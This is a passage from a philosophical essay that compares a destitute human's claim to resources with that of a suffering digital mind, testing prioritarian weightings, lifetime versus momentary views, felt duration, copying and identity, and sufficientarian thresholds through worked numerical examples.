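Prioritarians can reply that their weights are finite, so a small gain to the worst off can lose. In the standard case with a *b* of 0.02, suppose that the money would raise the digital mind by 5 instead of 20. Its gain would count 12.9, and the human's 13.5 would win. This is a good reply when a mind is hard to help but not extraordinarily badly off. It is much less convincing when the mind's level is extremely low, because exponential weights grow so fast. The table gives the weight of a gain to the digital mind, relative to a gain of the same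 size to the human at 10:

| Digital mind's level | *b* = 0.01 | *b* = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| -50 | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| -200 | 8.2 | 67 |
| -500 | 160 | 27,000 |
| -1,000 | 24,000 | 590 million |

With a *b* of 0.02, raising a mind at -1,000 by a millionth of a point would count for more than raising 30 humans from 10 to 30. The mind's priority is finite, but in practice the view is hard to tell apart from leximin. If help works, the mind's weight falls by a factor of about 7.4 for every 100 points of relief, so the money can eventually go to others. But a mind that barely improves would keep nearly all of its weight.

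A prioritarian could instead cap the weight, so that it rises as well-being falls but never exceeds, say, 10. The function would still be increasing and concave, and the mind at -1,000 would get at most about 12 times the weight of the human at 10. But priority among the very worst off would almost disappear, because a mind at -1,000 would get barely more weight than one at -500.

Lumer's definition rules out such a cap on a scale with no lowest point, because he requires the weight to fall more and more gently as well-being rises, so it must rise without limit as well-being falls. He avoids this difficulty by measuring lives from 0 to 1. He supposes that almost no human life falls below zero, because people near zero would take their own lives or die of grief, though he says his argument doesn't depend on this. A digital mind might be unable to die in either way, so a scale that stops at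 zero is much harder to defend for digital minds.

Another way to limit the weight is to base it on a being's rank instead of its level. With two beings and weights of 2 and 1, a gain to the worse-off being counts double whether that being is at -50 or -5,000. But rank-based weights violate Separability, as an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia shows. A change would raise Able from 50 to 54, lower Baker from 100 to 90 and leave Rick unaffected. With weights of 3, 2 and 1, the change is an improvement if Rick is at 70 but makes things worse if he is at 10, because Able is then no longer the worst off. If we used such a rule for digital minds, the misery of unrelated programs on a distant server could change whether we should help a hungry person or a suffering program.

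### When only one being is affected

Otsuka and Voorhoeve (2009), in *Why it matters that some are worse off than others*, object that priority weights give the wrong answer when a choice affects only one person. In their main example, a healthy young adult will soon develop one of two equally likely conditions. The severe one would confine her to bed, and the slight one would make it hard to walk more than two kilometres. She can have only one treatment, and she must have it before anyone knows which condition she will develop. The treatment for the severe condition would get her out of bed, though she would still need help to sit up or move about. The treatment for the slight condition would restore her to full health. She is indifferent between the two treatments, which Otsuka and Voorhoeve take to mean that both offer her the same expected gain.

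They think a well-meaning stranger choosing for her should be indifferent too. A prioritarian would choose the treatment for the severe condition, because its benefit would come at a lower level of well-being. An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia shows that this reasoning can lead to a choice that is worse for the patient on average. Suppose one treatment leaves her at 4 or 7 and the other leaves her at 2 or 10, with equal chances in each case. The second has the higher average, 6 against 5.5. But if the priority function is the square root, the first scores higher, 2.32 against 2.29. The prioritarian would therefore choose the first, even though its average is lower for the patient and nobody else benefits.

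Now suppose that half of a group will develop one condition and half the other. Otsuka and Voorhoeve agree that we should then treat those who face the severe condition. They conclude that being badly off matters more when different people's claims compete, and that the priority view misses this because it treats both cases alike. In their view, it overlooks the separateness of persons, because one person's gain doesn't make up for another's loss the way a gain can make up for a loss within one life.

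Parfit (2012), in *Another Defence of the Priority View*, replies that we should respect the patient's choice if she can tell us what she prefers, and that a prioritarian who also values autonomy can accept this. Priority affects the decision when she is unconscious and we don't know her wishes. We can then reasonably be more cautious on her behalf than she would need to be for herself. Weber reports a related point by Martin O'Neill, that although the young adult's indifference shows that the two gains are equally valuable to her, they may still differ in value from an impartial point of view.

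Parfit also argues that the contrast between one person and several is hard to maintain. Suppose that either Tom or Ted is very badly off and the other is very well off, but we don't know which. We can raise whoever is badly off from 10 to 20, or whoever is well off from 80 to 91. Otsuka agrees that we should help the one who is badly off. But Tom's prospects are the same as they would be if Ted were not involved and Tom might be at either level. If Tom could justly complain in the case with Ted that we had neglected him when he was badly off, Parfit sees no reason why he couldn't make the same complaint in the case without Ted. This seems the strongest part of Parfit's reply, because it doesn't rely on already finding the priority view attractive.

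Parfit is less persuasive when he compares two hells. In one, fifteen people each suffer a hundred years of agony. In the other, a billion people each suffer one minute of agony, which adds up to slightly more in total. Parfit thinks the first hell is clearly worse. Egalitarians can't explain why, because everyone within each hell is equally badly off, whereas prioritarians can say that each of the fifteen is far worse off than each of the billion. But this explanation works only if we judge how well off people are over their whole lives. At any given moment of agony, a person in the second hell may be just as badly off as a person in the first.

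In the same debate, *In Defence of the Priority View* (2012) accepts that prioritarians may disregard the unity of a single life, but denies that this objection straightforwardly damages the priority view as a theory of distributive justice. It presents the view as a plausible response to the separateness of persons. The dispute continues in *Why It Matters That Some Are Worse Off Than Those Who Could* (O'Brien, 2026), which discusses one of Otsuka's own cases, where prioritarians can explain an intuitive judgement and egalitarians apparently can't.

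Otsuka and Voorhoeve's objection does not change the verdict in the standard case, where the human and the digital mind have competing claims. They would also give priority to the worse off, though for a different reason. Their disagreement with Parfit would matter if an operator had to choose in advance between easing one digital mind's worst possible year and improving its best possible year by slightly more. Whether two copies of a program are one being or two would also matter, since on Otsuka and Voorhoeve's view only separate beings can have competing claims.

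## Lifetimes, moments and copies

The levels in the standard case, 10 for the human and -50 for the digital mind, are for a single year. But prioritarians usually apply their weights to whole lives. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's definition, each person has one number for each outcome, which measures their lifetime well-being. A digital mind might run for a week or for a thousand years, so the choice between years and lifetimes can decide whether it counts as worse off than a human.

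Compare the human with two digital minds:

| | Life so far | Lifetime total | Level now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital mind A | One week at -50 | About -1 | -50 |
| Human | 30 years at 10 | 300 | 10 |
| Digital mind B | 1,000 years at 40, then one at -50 | 39,950 | -50 |

A's total is close to zero because a week is about a fiftieth of a year. On the lifetime view, A is the worst off, then the human, then B. On the momentary view, A and B are equally badly off, and both are worse off than the human. A therefore comes before the human on both views, but B does so only on the momentary view.

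The lifetime and momentary views also give A different amounts of priority. Lifetime totals are much larger than yearly levels, so the exponential formula needs a smaller *b*. A very good human life of 80 years would total 8,000, which is 80 times a very good year, so *b* falls from 0.02 to 0.00025. A small gain to A then counts only 1.08 times as much as the same gain to the human, and a small gain to B counts about a twenty-thousandth as much. On the momentary view, where *b* is still 0.02, a small gain to either digital mind counts 3.3 times as much as the same gain to the human.

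### Reasons for judging lives and for judging moments

McKerlie (1997), in *Priority and Time*, distinguishes these two versions of the priority view and connects the lifetime version with the unity of a life. B's happy centuries and its present agony belong to the same being, so the good years can make up for the bad one in a way they couldn't if a stranger had enjoyed them. We reason like this when we accept a painful operation for the sake of our later health. B has already had far more than the human is ever likely to get. Prioritarians also need the lifetime version to explain Parfit's judgement about the two hells.

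The main argument for the momentary view is that past happiness doesn't make present agony hurt any less. *Health(care) and the temporal subject* discusses McKerlie's example of a city where people have a good youth and a bad old age. On a pure lifetime view, we have no stronger reason to improve old age than to improve youth, since either would make the whole life better. McKerlie thinks the city is clearly unjust. Other philosophers have challenged this, and the paper relies on the weaker claim that someone's situation at a particular time can sometimes give us a reason to put them first. If a developer gave every digital mind a happy first year and a miserable last one, it seems hard to deny that we would have a special reason to improve the last year.

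Momentary priority applies to future moments as well as the present one. The philosopher Frances Kamm calls a similar kind of priority "urgency", a name McKerlie thinks is misleading. On McKerlie's version, if we can save resources to relieve one person's severe pain next year or spend them on another person's milder pain today, we should save them. A digital mind that will certainly be at -50 next year therefore has as strong a claim as one that is at -50 today.

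McKerlie's later paper, *Dimensions of Equality* (2001), argues that priority is easier to apply to particular times than equality is. His earlier paper helps to explain why. An egalitarian has to decide which parts of two lives to compare, such as the parts that happen at the same time or each person's old age. Digital minds would make this very awkward, because a fast one could live through a century in the time a human lives through an hour, and software has no old age. A prioritarian only needs to know how good or bad each period is for the being who lives through it.

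Some philosophers object that the momentary view penalises minds for waiting for a larger reward. Suppose a digital mind can have either two years at 20, or one year at 0 followed by one at 45. The second option gives it more well-being and affects nobody else. But on the momentary view, with *b* at 0.02, the first option is worth 33.0 and the second 29.7, so the mind makes the outcome worse by waiting. This resembles Otsuka and Voorhoeve's objection about the patient with two possible conditions, except that it involves no uncertainty. Crisp (2003) remarks in *Equality, Priority, and Compassion* that it may be reasonable to avoid severe suffering now even if this makes one's life as a whole less valuable. This could serve as a partial reply, but it is much less convincing here because the worse year is neutral and involves no severe suffering.

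### Mixed views

Crisp thinks we need both kinds of judgement, and gives two cases. In the first, we can give a spare cinema ticket to either Rich or Poor. Rich's welfare is usually at 100 but is at 10 today because of a bad headache, while Poor's is always at 10. The ticket would briefly raise either person's welfare by 1. Crisp thinks compassion favours Poor, although the two are equally badly off today.

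In the second case, Rich is dying painfully over several days. Her life as a whole rates 100, but she is now at 5. Pain relief would raise her to 25 for those days and her life as a whole to 101. The same money could instead raise Poor from 30 to 31 for the rest of her life. Crisp thinks compassion favours Rich in this case, and he adds that present suffering seems especially important when we judge how someone is doing at a particular time.

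B closely resembles Rich on her deathbed. But Rich gains 20 points at the time and Poor gains only 1, whereas in the standard case the gains are equal. In the cinema case the momentary gains are equal, but so are the momentary levels. We can't learn from either case what to do when one being is worse off now, the other has had the worse life, and both would gain the same amount. Crisp says we don't need to go further into the matter, but we would need to if we had to choose between B and the human.

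McKerlie describes a way to combine the two views in one calculation. We first weight the well-being in each period by how good or bad that period is, and add up the results to get the value of the life. We then give priority to lives that contain little value. With *b* at 0.02 for the first step, a year at 10 is worth 9.1, a year at 40 is worth 27.5 and a year at -50 is worth -86. A's life then contains about -1.6, the human's about 272 and B's about 27,400, so the order is the same as on the simple lifetime view.

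Now suppose the money would raise either B or the human by 20 points for a year. In the first step, B's relief is worth more than the human's, at 44.8 against 13.5. But B's long happy past reduces the weight of its gain in the second step. If *b* is 0.00025 there, the human's gain ends up counting roughly 270 times as much as B's. McKerlie grants that preferring a smaller gain in value to a larger one might seem unacceptable, but thinks that people who believe in the unity of a life should be willing to do it.

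Someone could also keep the two views separate and weigh them against each other. This would strengthen B's claim, because its present agony would keep the full weight it has on the momentary view. But we would then have to say how much each view counts, and Crisp's cases are too few to settle that.

### Minds that live for a week

A lifetime total can be low because the life was bad or because it was short. A digital mind might run for one week at 100, as happy as a human in a very good year, and never suffer. Its lifetime total would be 1.9, which a human at 10 reaches in ten weeks. On the lifetime view, this mind is therefore worse off than the destitute 30-year-old and nearly every other human. The exceptions are very young babies and people whose lives have contained about as much bad as good, or more bad.

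How serious this problem is depends on the strength of priority. With *b* at 0.00025, a gain to the blissful mind counts about 1.08 times as much as the same gain to the human, so a slightly larger benefit to the human would outweigh it. Under leximin, which gives the worst off absolute priority, any improvement to the blissful mind's week would take priority over feeding the human.

Shulman and Bostrom expect that developers might routinely delete obsolete minds and replace them with newer ones, which would produce enormous numbers of short lives. Such minds could be psychologically mature and able to run for a very long time. If dying young when one could have lived long is a great deprivation, or very unfair, these minds might have an especially strong claim to the resources that would keep them running. This argument seems right, but it supports only giving them more time, whereas the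 lifetime view gives priority to every benefit they could receive, including a slightly more pleasant week.

Crisp considers a similar problem, in which a contented dog has a lifetime welfare of 3 and a thousand humans in considerable pain are at 6. On most theories, a dog's life contains less welfare than a human's, partly because it is shorter. If those with the lowest totals come first, giving the dog better biscuits over its lifetime could take precedence over relieving the humans' pain. Crisp is prepared to take this conclusion seriously, since an impartial observer might feel compassion for the dog for having such limited capacities.

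He also mentions an alternative from the philosopher Jeff McMahan, who judges a being's fortune partly by the lives that were possible for it, given its psychological capacities. On this view, a contented dog isn't unfortunate, because its life could hardly have gone better. The view is less helpful for digital minds, because almost any program could run for longer if someone paid for the hardware. The blissful mind would therefore count as very unfortunate when its week ended.

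Another option is to use the average level over a life instead of the total. A then averages -50, the human 10 and B 39.9, while the blissful mind averages 100 and is the best off of all. This solves the problem of short happy lives but creates worse ones. Suppose the blissful mind asks to go on living, and we give it another 50 years at 90. Its total would rise from 1.9 to about 4,500, but its average would fall from 100 to about 90, so the average view implies that we would make it worse off. Or suppose A, after its week at -50, suffers for ten more years at -40. Its average would rise to about -40, so the average view implies that those ten years of suffering would leave it better off. This seems a decisive objection to using averages for this purpose.

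A strict lifetime view must also count the future. If A would otherwise run at -50 for 50 years, its total would be about -2,500, and a small gain to it would count twice as much as the same gain to a human whose total was 300. If its operator planned to delete it tomorrow, A would lose almost all of that extra priority. It is strange that a plan to delete a suffering mind would weaken its claim to relief today. The momentary view avoids this and the problem of the blissful week, because it puts A at -50 and the blissful mind at 100 however long each lasts. Its drawback is that it never treats a being as worse off because its life was short.

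### Time on the clock and time in experience

B's thousand good years are counted in the time B experiences. Shulman and Bostrom argue that for a fast digital mind, experienced time seems to be the right measure of how much well-being a longer life adds. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) make the more general claim that if a computer runs the same computation in half the time, the quantity and quality of the experience stay the same.

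The ranking depends on this assumption. Suppose B runs a thousand times faster than a human brain. Its thousand good years then take one calendar year, and its bad year takes less than nine hours. If we measure well-being by clock time, B's lifetime total falls from 39,950 to about 40, below the human's 300. Measuring by clock time also reduces the benefit we can give B, because relief that lasts for one of its years would last less than nine hours. The gains in the standard case are equal only if experienced time is the right measure.

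A common defence of measuring time from the inside is that we already measure happiness and suffering that way. *The Subject in Subjective Time*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that this defence ignores the idea that time measures how much of an experience there is, and that it seems irrelevant to theories on which well-being is more than pleasure and pain. The defence also doesn't explain what subjective time is.

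In *Welfare and Felt Duration* (2025), Mogensen asks whether felt duration matters in itself and concludes that we have no good account on which it does. He first separates felt duration from beliefs about duration. Someone who is in pain for six minutes but believes it was five is no better off for the mistake. If felt duration matters, it must be because the experience itself differs in some way, so he examines two theories of what that difference might be.

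On one theory, time feels slow when we notice that our thoughts are moving quickly compared with events around us. This fits reports from people in mortal danger, such as a student whose steering failed at 60 miles an hour and who said the few seconds before the car stopped seemed like five minutes. But Mogensen sees no reason why a pain should be worse merely because the sufferer's thoughts run faster relative to the outside world. Faster thinking might make a pain more intense, for example by changing how much attention it gets, but that would be a difference in intensity, not duration.

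The other theory divides experience into separate frames, like a film, so that an event feels longer if it takes up more of them. There is some evidence for frames in human vision. People who watch a spinning disc in steady light can see it turn backwards, as wagon wheels seem to do in films. Mogensen argues against measuring a pain by the number of frames it fills, because a mind with continuous experience seems possible and the count gives absurd results for it. If each unbroken stretch of consciousness counts as one experience, eight hours of pain would be no worse for such a mind than one second.

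Frames might still matter if there were unconscious gaps between them, because a higher frame rate could fill more of the gaps with pain. But this would make the pain worse only by making it take up more clock time, so the effect would be limited. If frames and gaps were equally long, closing every gap would only double the amount of pain. So a digital mind that ran a million times faster than a brain wouldn't suffer a million times as much per hour.

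The strongest intuition on the other side comes from a thought experiment about simulation. Mogensen imagines that tiny probes record everything that happens in the nervous system of a woman, Simone, from birth to death. Engineers later simulate her whole life several times, in less than an hour on some runs and over decades on others. Many people conclude that if each simulation has exactly her experiences, each contains as much pleasure and pain as her life did.

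One argument for this conclusion is that Simone and her copies couldn't tell their lives apart from the inside. Mogensen points out that to test this we have to decide which moments of the two lives to compare. If we match them by the clock, the lives are easy to tell apart, since one may be in old age while the other is in childhood. If we match them by experienced time, we assume what we set out to prove. It also isn't enough that some way of matching them exists. Suppose one mind with almost no memory feels a constant pain for one second, and another feels the same pain for two seconds. We can match every moment of the first with a moment of the second so that no pair differs, yet the second mind surely has more pain.

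A defender could instead match the moments by steps of computation. The two-second pain might then take twice as many steps, while Simone's fast and slow lives take the same number. But this assumes that the speed of the steps is irrelevant. Mogensen considers a similar argument, which relies on the fact that the standard abstract model of a computer leaves out how long each step takes. He replies that conscious experience happens in real time, so a model without time is probably incomplete.

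These replies weaken the case for experienced time, but the alternative is also hard to accept. If only clock time matters, an 80-year human life replayed in an hour contains about a 700,000th of the original pleasure and pain, although the person in it falls in love, raises children and grieves exactly as before. Mogensen doesn't claim to have ruled out a better theory of felt duration. Experienced time still seems the more reasonable working assumption, but claims that depend on a digital mind's speed are much less secure than claims that depend on how bad its moments are.

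### One being or a thousand

Suppose a company runs a thousand copies of digital mind A for one week each, all at -50. If each copy is a separate being, each has a lifetime total of about -1, and with *b* at 0.00025 the weight on a small gain is almost exactly 1. If the copies are all one being, its total is about -959 and the weight is 1.27. With a million copies, the single being's total would be about -959,000 and its weight would have more than a hundred digits, while separate beings would still have weights of almost exactly 1.

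Shulman and Bostrom note that it may be unclear whether a copy is a new person or another instance of the person it was copied from. Bostrom and Shulman are more confident that, other things equal, two runs of the same program produce twice as much experience as one. If so, the thousand copies contain a thousand weeks of suffering whether they are one being or many. A utilitarian needs only that total, but a lifetime prioritarian also has to know how to divide the suffering into lives, and there are at least three ways to do it.

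The simplest option is to treat the underlying model as the being, so that every copy of the same program belongs to one life. This gives the suffering copies the total of -959, but happy copies elsewhere also add to that total. If the company runs a million more copies for a week each at 40, the total rises to about 766,000, and the thousand suffering copies lose almost all their priority. No copy feels both the happiness and the suffering, so it is hard to see how one could make up for the other. Bostrom and Shulman do compare related instances with stages of one person's life, but they do so to suggest that instances might share rights and responsibilities, for example over intellectual property or reputation, which is possible without sharing experiences.

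We could instead count each running instance as a being, from startup to shutdown. The thousand copies are then a thousand beings at about -1, each slightly worse off than the human with 300. This fits the fact that each copy suffers separately, but it makes priority depend on engineering details. An operator who restarted a program every week would turn one year at -50 into 52 lives at about -1, even if the program remembered everything. Moving the program to another server might also start a new life. Bostrom and Shulman think such a move can give a mind everything it has reason to want from survival, which suggests that the life continues.

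The remaining option is to count each continuous stream of experience as one life. Strictly applied, this would divide human lives too, because most of us lose consciousness in dreamless sleep. The destitute human would become thousands of beings who each live for a day and have a total of about 0.03. To avoid that, we have to count streams linked by memory and other psychological connections as the same life. Restarts and server moves then don't divide a life as long as those connections survive, and copies that never share experiences remain separate.

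But this proposal makes the ranking depend on memory. Suppose an operator erases everything that connects B to its thousand happy years just before its bad year begins. If the erasure starts a new life, the suffering mind's total is -50 instead of 39,950, and it moves from far above the human to below them. This seems reasonable, since those years can hardly console a mind that has no connection with them. Copying a mind in the middle of its life raises a harder problem. If B splits into a thousand copies after its happy years and each copy then suffers for a week, all of them remember the same past. If we credit all of that past happiness to each copy, we count a thousand years of happiness a thousand times. If we divide it between them, each copy's total is only about 39, so copying reduces how much B's past counts for each mind that remembers it.

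The momentary view is much less sensitive to all this. Each copy is at -50 while it runs, whether it is a separate being or part of a larger one, so a small gain to it has the same weight. The exception would be a version that added up the levels of copies running at the same time and put the model at -50,000, but nobody feels anything that bad. (Whether a thousand such claims together should outweigh one human's is a question about aggregation.)

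Following connected experience seems the best of the three proposals for a lifetime prioritarian, because the main argument for the lifetime view is that good years can compensate the being who lived through them. But the connections come in degrees, since a copy might keep half of its memories, or keep its character and lose its plans. Parfit held that a person's identity over time consists only in such connections. McKerlie explains that this could lead us to think the unity of a life matters less, both over time and at a single time, which would weaken both lifetime and momentary priority and bring us closer to utilitarianism. McKerlie doubts that we have to go that far, because the connections might always have been the reason the unity of a life mattered to us. In that case, a lifetime prioritarian could count B's happy years in proportion to how strongly the suffering mind is still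 connected to them.

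## Where a threshold of enough places each side

A lifetime prioritarian has to decide how much a mind's happy past still counts when the mind is suffering now. Sufficientarians face a similar decision, because a being can have more than enough over its whole life and far too little this year. In *The Doctrine of Sufficiency*, which defends the sufficiency view, Benbaji holds that relieving the severe pain of someone whose life is good overall is more important than giving a tiny pleasure to someone whose life is bad. He concludes that sufficientarians can't look only at whole lives. The standard case covers a single year, so suppose that a being has enough if its level for that year is at least 25.

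Neither the human, at 10, nor the digital mind, at -50, has enough. Help would raise the human to 30 or the digital mind to -30. Which of them a sufficientarian should help depends on how we measure insufficiency. The verdicts on the standard case are again inferences.

### Heads, shortfalls and squared shortfalls

The simplest rule is to maximise the number of beings who have enough. It favours the human, who crosses the threshold while the digital mind doesn't. Knight, in *Enough Is Too Much*, links this rule to Frankfurt and describes the common "inverted priority" objection to it. Under the rule, a small benefit to someone just below the threshold can outweigh a huge benefit to someone far below it. Suppose we could raise the human from 24 to 26 or the digital mind from -50 to 24. The rule would have us help the human, although the digital mind would gain 37 times as much and escape its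 agony entirely.

Benbaji calls the rule obviously unacceptable because it implies that, if neither of two people could reach the threshold, it would not matter whether one died painfully at ten and the other painlessly at twenty. The objection seems decisive, so the fact that the rule favors the human does little to support the human's claim.

A better rule is to reduce the total shortfall. Helping the human removes a shortfall of 15. Helping the digital mind cuts its shortfall from 75 to 55, a reduction of 20, so the digital mind comes first. The margin is only five points, and it arises because the last five of the human's 20 points take them from 25 to 30 and so don't reduce any shortfall. The rule gives no extra weight to how badly off the digital mind is. If the help raised the digital mind by only 14 points, the human would come first, however terrible the digital mind's condition.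 Benbaji makes the same complaint about treating everyone below the line alike, because it would then be no better to give a small benefit to someone with a violent cancer than to someone with a chronic skin disease whose life is almost good enough.

Squaring each shortfall before adding them avoids this problem, because it gives large shortfalls more weight. The human's squared shortfall falls from 225 to 0. The digital mind's falls from 5,625 to 3,025, a reduction of 2,600. Helping the digital mind now reduces the total more than eleven times as much as helping the human, and it would still reduce the total more if it raised the digital mind by only 2 points.

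Economists use the same three rules to measure poverty. In 1984 James Foster, Joel Greer and Erik Thorbecke proposed a family of measures that starts with each poor person's distance below the poverty line, as a fraction of the line. We raise that fraction to a chosen power and average the results over the whole population, counting everyone above the line as zero. A power of 0 gives the share of people who are poor, because each poor person counts as 1. A power of 1 gives the average poverty gap, and a power of 2 gives the average squared gap, which is more sensitive to extreme poverty.

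The parallel is imperfect because consumption cannot fall below zero, but well-being can. A person's poverty gap therefore never exceeds 1, and neither does its square, while the digital mind's gap is 75 divided by 25, or 3, and a mind at -1,000 would have a gap of 41. If we set the threshold at zero, we would also have to divide by zero, so it is better to use the shortfalls themselves.

Even without a floor, squaring gives much less extra weight to the worse off than the exponential form of the priority view does. A small gain to a mind at -1,000 counts about 68 times as much as the same gain to the human at 10 under squaring, and 590 million times as much under the exponential form with a *b* of 0.02.

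### How much depends on the line

The table shows what happens to the three rules when the line moves and everything else in the standard case stays the same.

| Threshold | Who crosses it with help | Shortfall removed (human / digital mind) | Squared shortfall removed (human / digital mind) |
|---|---|---|---|
| -40 | Digital mind | 0 / 10 | 0 / 100 |
| 0 | Neither | 0 / 20 | 0 / 1,600 |
| 25 | Human | 15 / 20 | 225 / 2,600 |
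| 40 | Neither | 20 / 20 | 800 / 3,200 |
| 100 | Neither | 20 / 20 | 3,200 / 5,600 |

A headcount can favour the digital mind, the human or neither, depending only on where the line is set. In the standard case, summing shortfalls never favours the human, and it gives a tie once the line reaches 30. Squaring the shortfalls favours the digital mind at every line in the table, but by less as the line rises. At a line of 1,000 the advantage would be only 6%, because both beings would be so far below the line that the 60-point gap between them would hardly matter.

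A threshold of 0 makes the largest difference. "Enough" then means that a being's year is not bad for it overall. The human at 10 already has that much, so only the digital mind has a claim. A sufficientarian who used this threshold would give the human no priority, even if they lacked secure food or shelter. If a bad harvest took them to -5, they would have a claim.

*Shielding Sufficientarianism from the Shift* (Nielsen 2017) describes a dilemma that critics raise about where to draw the line. If we set it high, for instance at contentment, we count mild discontent as a deficiency alongside hunger and suffering, which understates their urgency. If we set it low, at basic needs, we ignore enormous differences among people above it. A version of this dilemma arises in the standard case, where a line high enough to put the human below it also puts many fairly comfortable people below it, while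 a line at neutral leaves someone who is destitute above it.

Small errors also matter, because moving the line from 9 to 11 takes the human from having no claim to being the only one who crosses it. As the survey ladder showed, nobody can measure a poor person's well-being that precisely.

### Whether software can have enough

In a passage that Knight quotes, Frankfurt writes that a person has enough money if they are content, or if it is reasonable for them to be content, with having no more than they have. *Is Harry Frankfurt's 'Doctrine of Sufficiency' Sufficient?* interprets this as a standard that can vary with a person's aims and circumstances. We can restate it for a digital mind by replacing money with computing power, repairs or whatever else could improve its condition.

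Actual contentment would be a poor test, because a developer could train one mind to accept anything and another to want more however much it had. The threshold therefore has to depend on when contentment is reasonable. It doesn't seem reasonable for a mind to be content with agony that someone could relieve, or for a human to be content without secure food. Both are therefore below the threshold, but this standard doesn't measure how far below, so we can't use it to decide whom to help. It also has an odd result if no amount of resources would ease the digital mind's agony. The mind might then already have "enough" resources, since more would do nothing for it.

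Crisp draws the line at the level where an impartial and compassionate observer would stop feeling compassion. Beings below the line have absolute priority over beings above it, as long as the benefit isn't trivial. Among those below it, a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. Crisp states this principle for any being, without reference to food, ageing or shelter, so it applies directly to a digital mind. It would favour the digital mind in the standard case unless the line were so low that neither being was below it.

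The level at which compassion ends is harder to place. Crisp's intuition is that eighty years of high-quality life on this planet is enough, and probably more than enough, for anyone. But he wonders whether the observer would set the line much higher if the universe contained trillions of beings far better off than anyone here, as Shulman and Bostrom's super-beneficiaries would be. If their existence raised the line to 1,000, the squared rule would give the mind in agony almost no advantage over the human. It would be strange for ecstatic minds elsewhere to weaken a suffering mind's claim, which seems a good reason not to base the line on the best-off. More generally, Benbaji argues that an impartial observer's compassion should have reasons, so we can still ask why it stops at one level rather than another.

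Basic needs may look like a firmer standard. Benbaji starts from the popular idea that meeting one person's need comes before satisfying another's mere desire, and concludes that a need matters morally only if leaving it unmet would make someone badly off. Bill Gates, for example, needs a private jet if he wants to fly around the world at a moment's notice, but this gives nobody a reason to buy him one.

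A conventional list of needs, such as food, clean water and housing, would give the human the only claim, because software needs none of these things. But on Benbaji's account, food is on the list because people are badly off without it. Whatever would relieve the digital mind's agony has the same importance for the digital mind, so leaving it off the list would be arbitrary. Nielsen's examples of deficiencies include suffering itself, together with hunger, illness and oppression. Others are harder to translate. Martha Nussbaum's list of central human capabilities, which Knight discusses, includes being able to live to the end of a human life of normal length, and software has no normal length of life. (We could adjust the standard to each being's capacities, but that changes what "enough" means.)

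The philosopher Henry Shue defends a right to subsistence in his 1980 book *Basic Rights*. It covers clean air and water, adequate food, clothing and shelter, and minimal preventive health care. He argues that nobody can enjoy any other right without these things. The list concerns human bodies, but the argument extends to digital minds, which can't enjoy any right without electricity and working hardware. Their closest equivalent of subsistence would be the means to keep running. The digital mind in the standard case already has this, and the human lacks secure subsistence, so only the human would have a claim.

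However, Shue uses the same argument to defend a right to physical security, which includes freedom from torture. Constant agony could prevent a mind from enjoying its other rights, just as torture prevents a person from enjoying theirs. If we translate the right to subsistence by asking what it is for, we should translate the right to security in the same way, and then both beings have a basic claim. Since Shue regards both rights as basic, his argument gives us no reason to put subsistence before escape from agony.

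### More than one line

To solve the problem of the cancer patient and the skin disease, Benbaji draws several lines. For example, he distinguishes lives that are "just bad" from lives that are not worth living. He gives a benefit more weight the more lines its recipient is below. With lines at 25 and 0, the digital mind is below both and the human is below only the line at 25, so the digital mind comes first when the benefits are equal.

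The digital mind's priority isn't absolute. Suppose that each point counts as 3 below 0, 2 from 0 to 25 and 1 above 25. The human's gain is then worth 35 and the digital mind's is worth 60. If the digital mind could gain only 11 points, worth 33, the human would come first. Benbaji doesn't supply weights, and different ones would change how large the human's gain had to be to take priority.

On Benbaji's view, equal benefits to people between the same two neighbouring lines matter equally. A human in a famine at -70 and the digital mind at -50 are both below 0, so neither has priority, whereas on the priority view the human would come first. Benbaji defends this with an example. Alice and Bob are both very ill and in great pain, but their lives are still worth living. Alice has five years left and Bob has three. One dose of a medicine would give either of them a happy, pain-free year. Alice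 is better off than Bob because she will live longer, but Benbaji sees no reason to give Bob priority, since Alice's pains are no easier to bear.

He admits that the example is not conclusive, and it seems to support a narrower point. Alice's advantage is extra time, while the benefit is relief from pain, which both feel equally. If Bob's pain were also much worse than Alice's, it would be harder to deny that he had a stronger claim. The famine victim at -70 is worse off than the digital mind in this way. We could separate them with another line at -60, but we would need a reason for that line, and with enough lines the view would become the priority view with small steps.

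Robert Huseby distinguishes two levels that are usually treated as one: the level that it is especially important to reach, and a possibly much higher level above which justice makes no further demands (Hickey 2023, *Sufficiency, Limits, and Multi-Threshold Views*). On his view, everyone below the higher level has absolute priority over everyone above it. If the two levels were 0 and 100, the human at 10 would keep a claim of justice and would come before any super-beneficiary. This is a clear improvement on a single level at 0, but it leaves open how to weigh the human's claim against that of a mind below both levels.

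Hickey combines a minimum with a maximum, a limit on how many resources anyone may have. In his example, ten people share 30 units and each is entitled to 2, so nobody can have more than the 12 left after the other nine get their 2 each. A maximum helps identify who should pay, and if the rich paid more, we might be able to help both the human and the digital mind. But it doesn't determine whom to help while the budget is too small for both. A limit on resources is also a poor fit for digital minds, because a mind might use an entire data centre and still be in agony.

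In *Sufficient Level and Beverly Hills*, Cholewa proposes a fixed threshold, based on Crisp's, and a second that depends on relative fairness. If digital minds became extremely well off, the second threshold would presumably rise, and a human at 30 might no longer have enough by that standard. This could protect humans in a society dominated by prosperous digital minds, but it wouldn't settle a conflict between a human and a suffering digital mind.

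### A change in the weight of reasons

The political philosopher Liam Shields keeps a single threshold but makes a weaker claim about it. According to Vandamme's *Why not More Equality?*, Shields holds that we have weighty reasons to secure at least enough of some goods for people, and not merely as a means to something else. He adds the "shift thesis", that the rate at which our reasons to benefit people change in weight is discontinuous at the point where they have enough. In terms of the priority view, the priority weight abruptly starts to fall at a different rate at the threshold. We still have reasons to help people above the threshold, and equality or priority may still apply there.

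In a simple version of this, each point above 25 counts 1, and the weight rises by 0.1 for every point a being is below that line. The weight is then 2.5 at 10 and 8.5 at -50, so the human's gain is worth 31.25 and the digital mind's is worth 150. We get the same totals by adding a twentieth of the reduction in squared shortfall to the plain gain of 20. The digital mind comes first by nearly five to one, but this ratio depends on the figure of 0.1, which the shift thesis doesn't determine.

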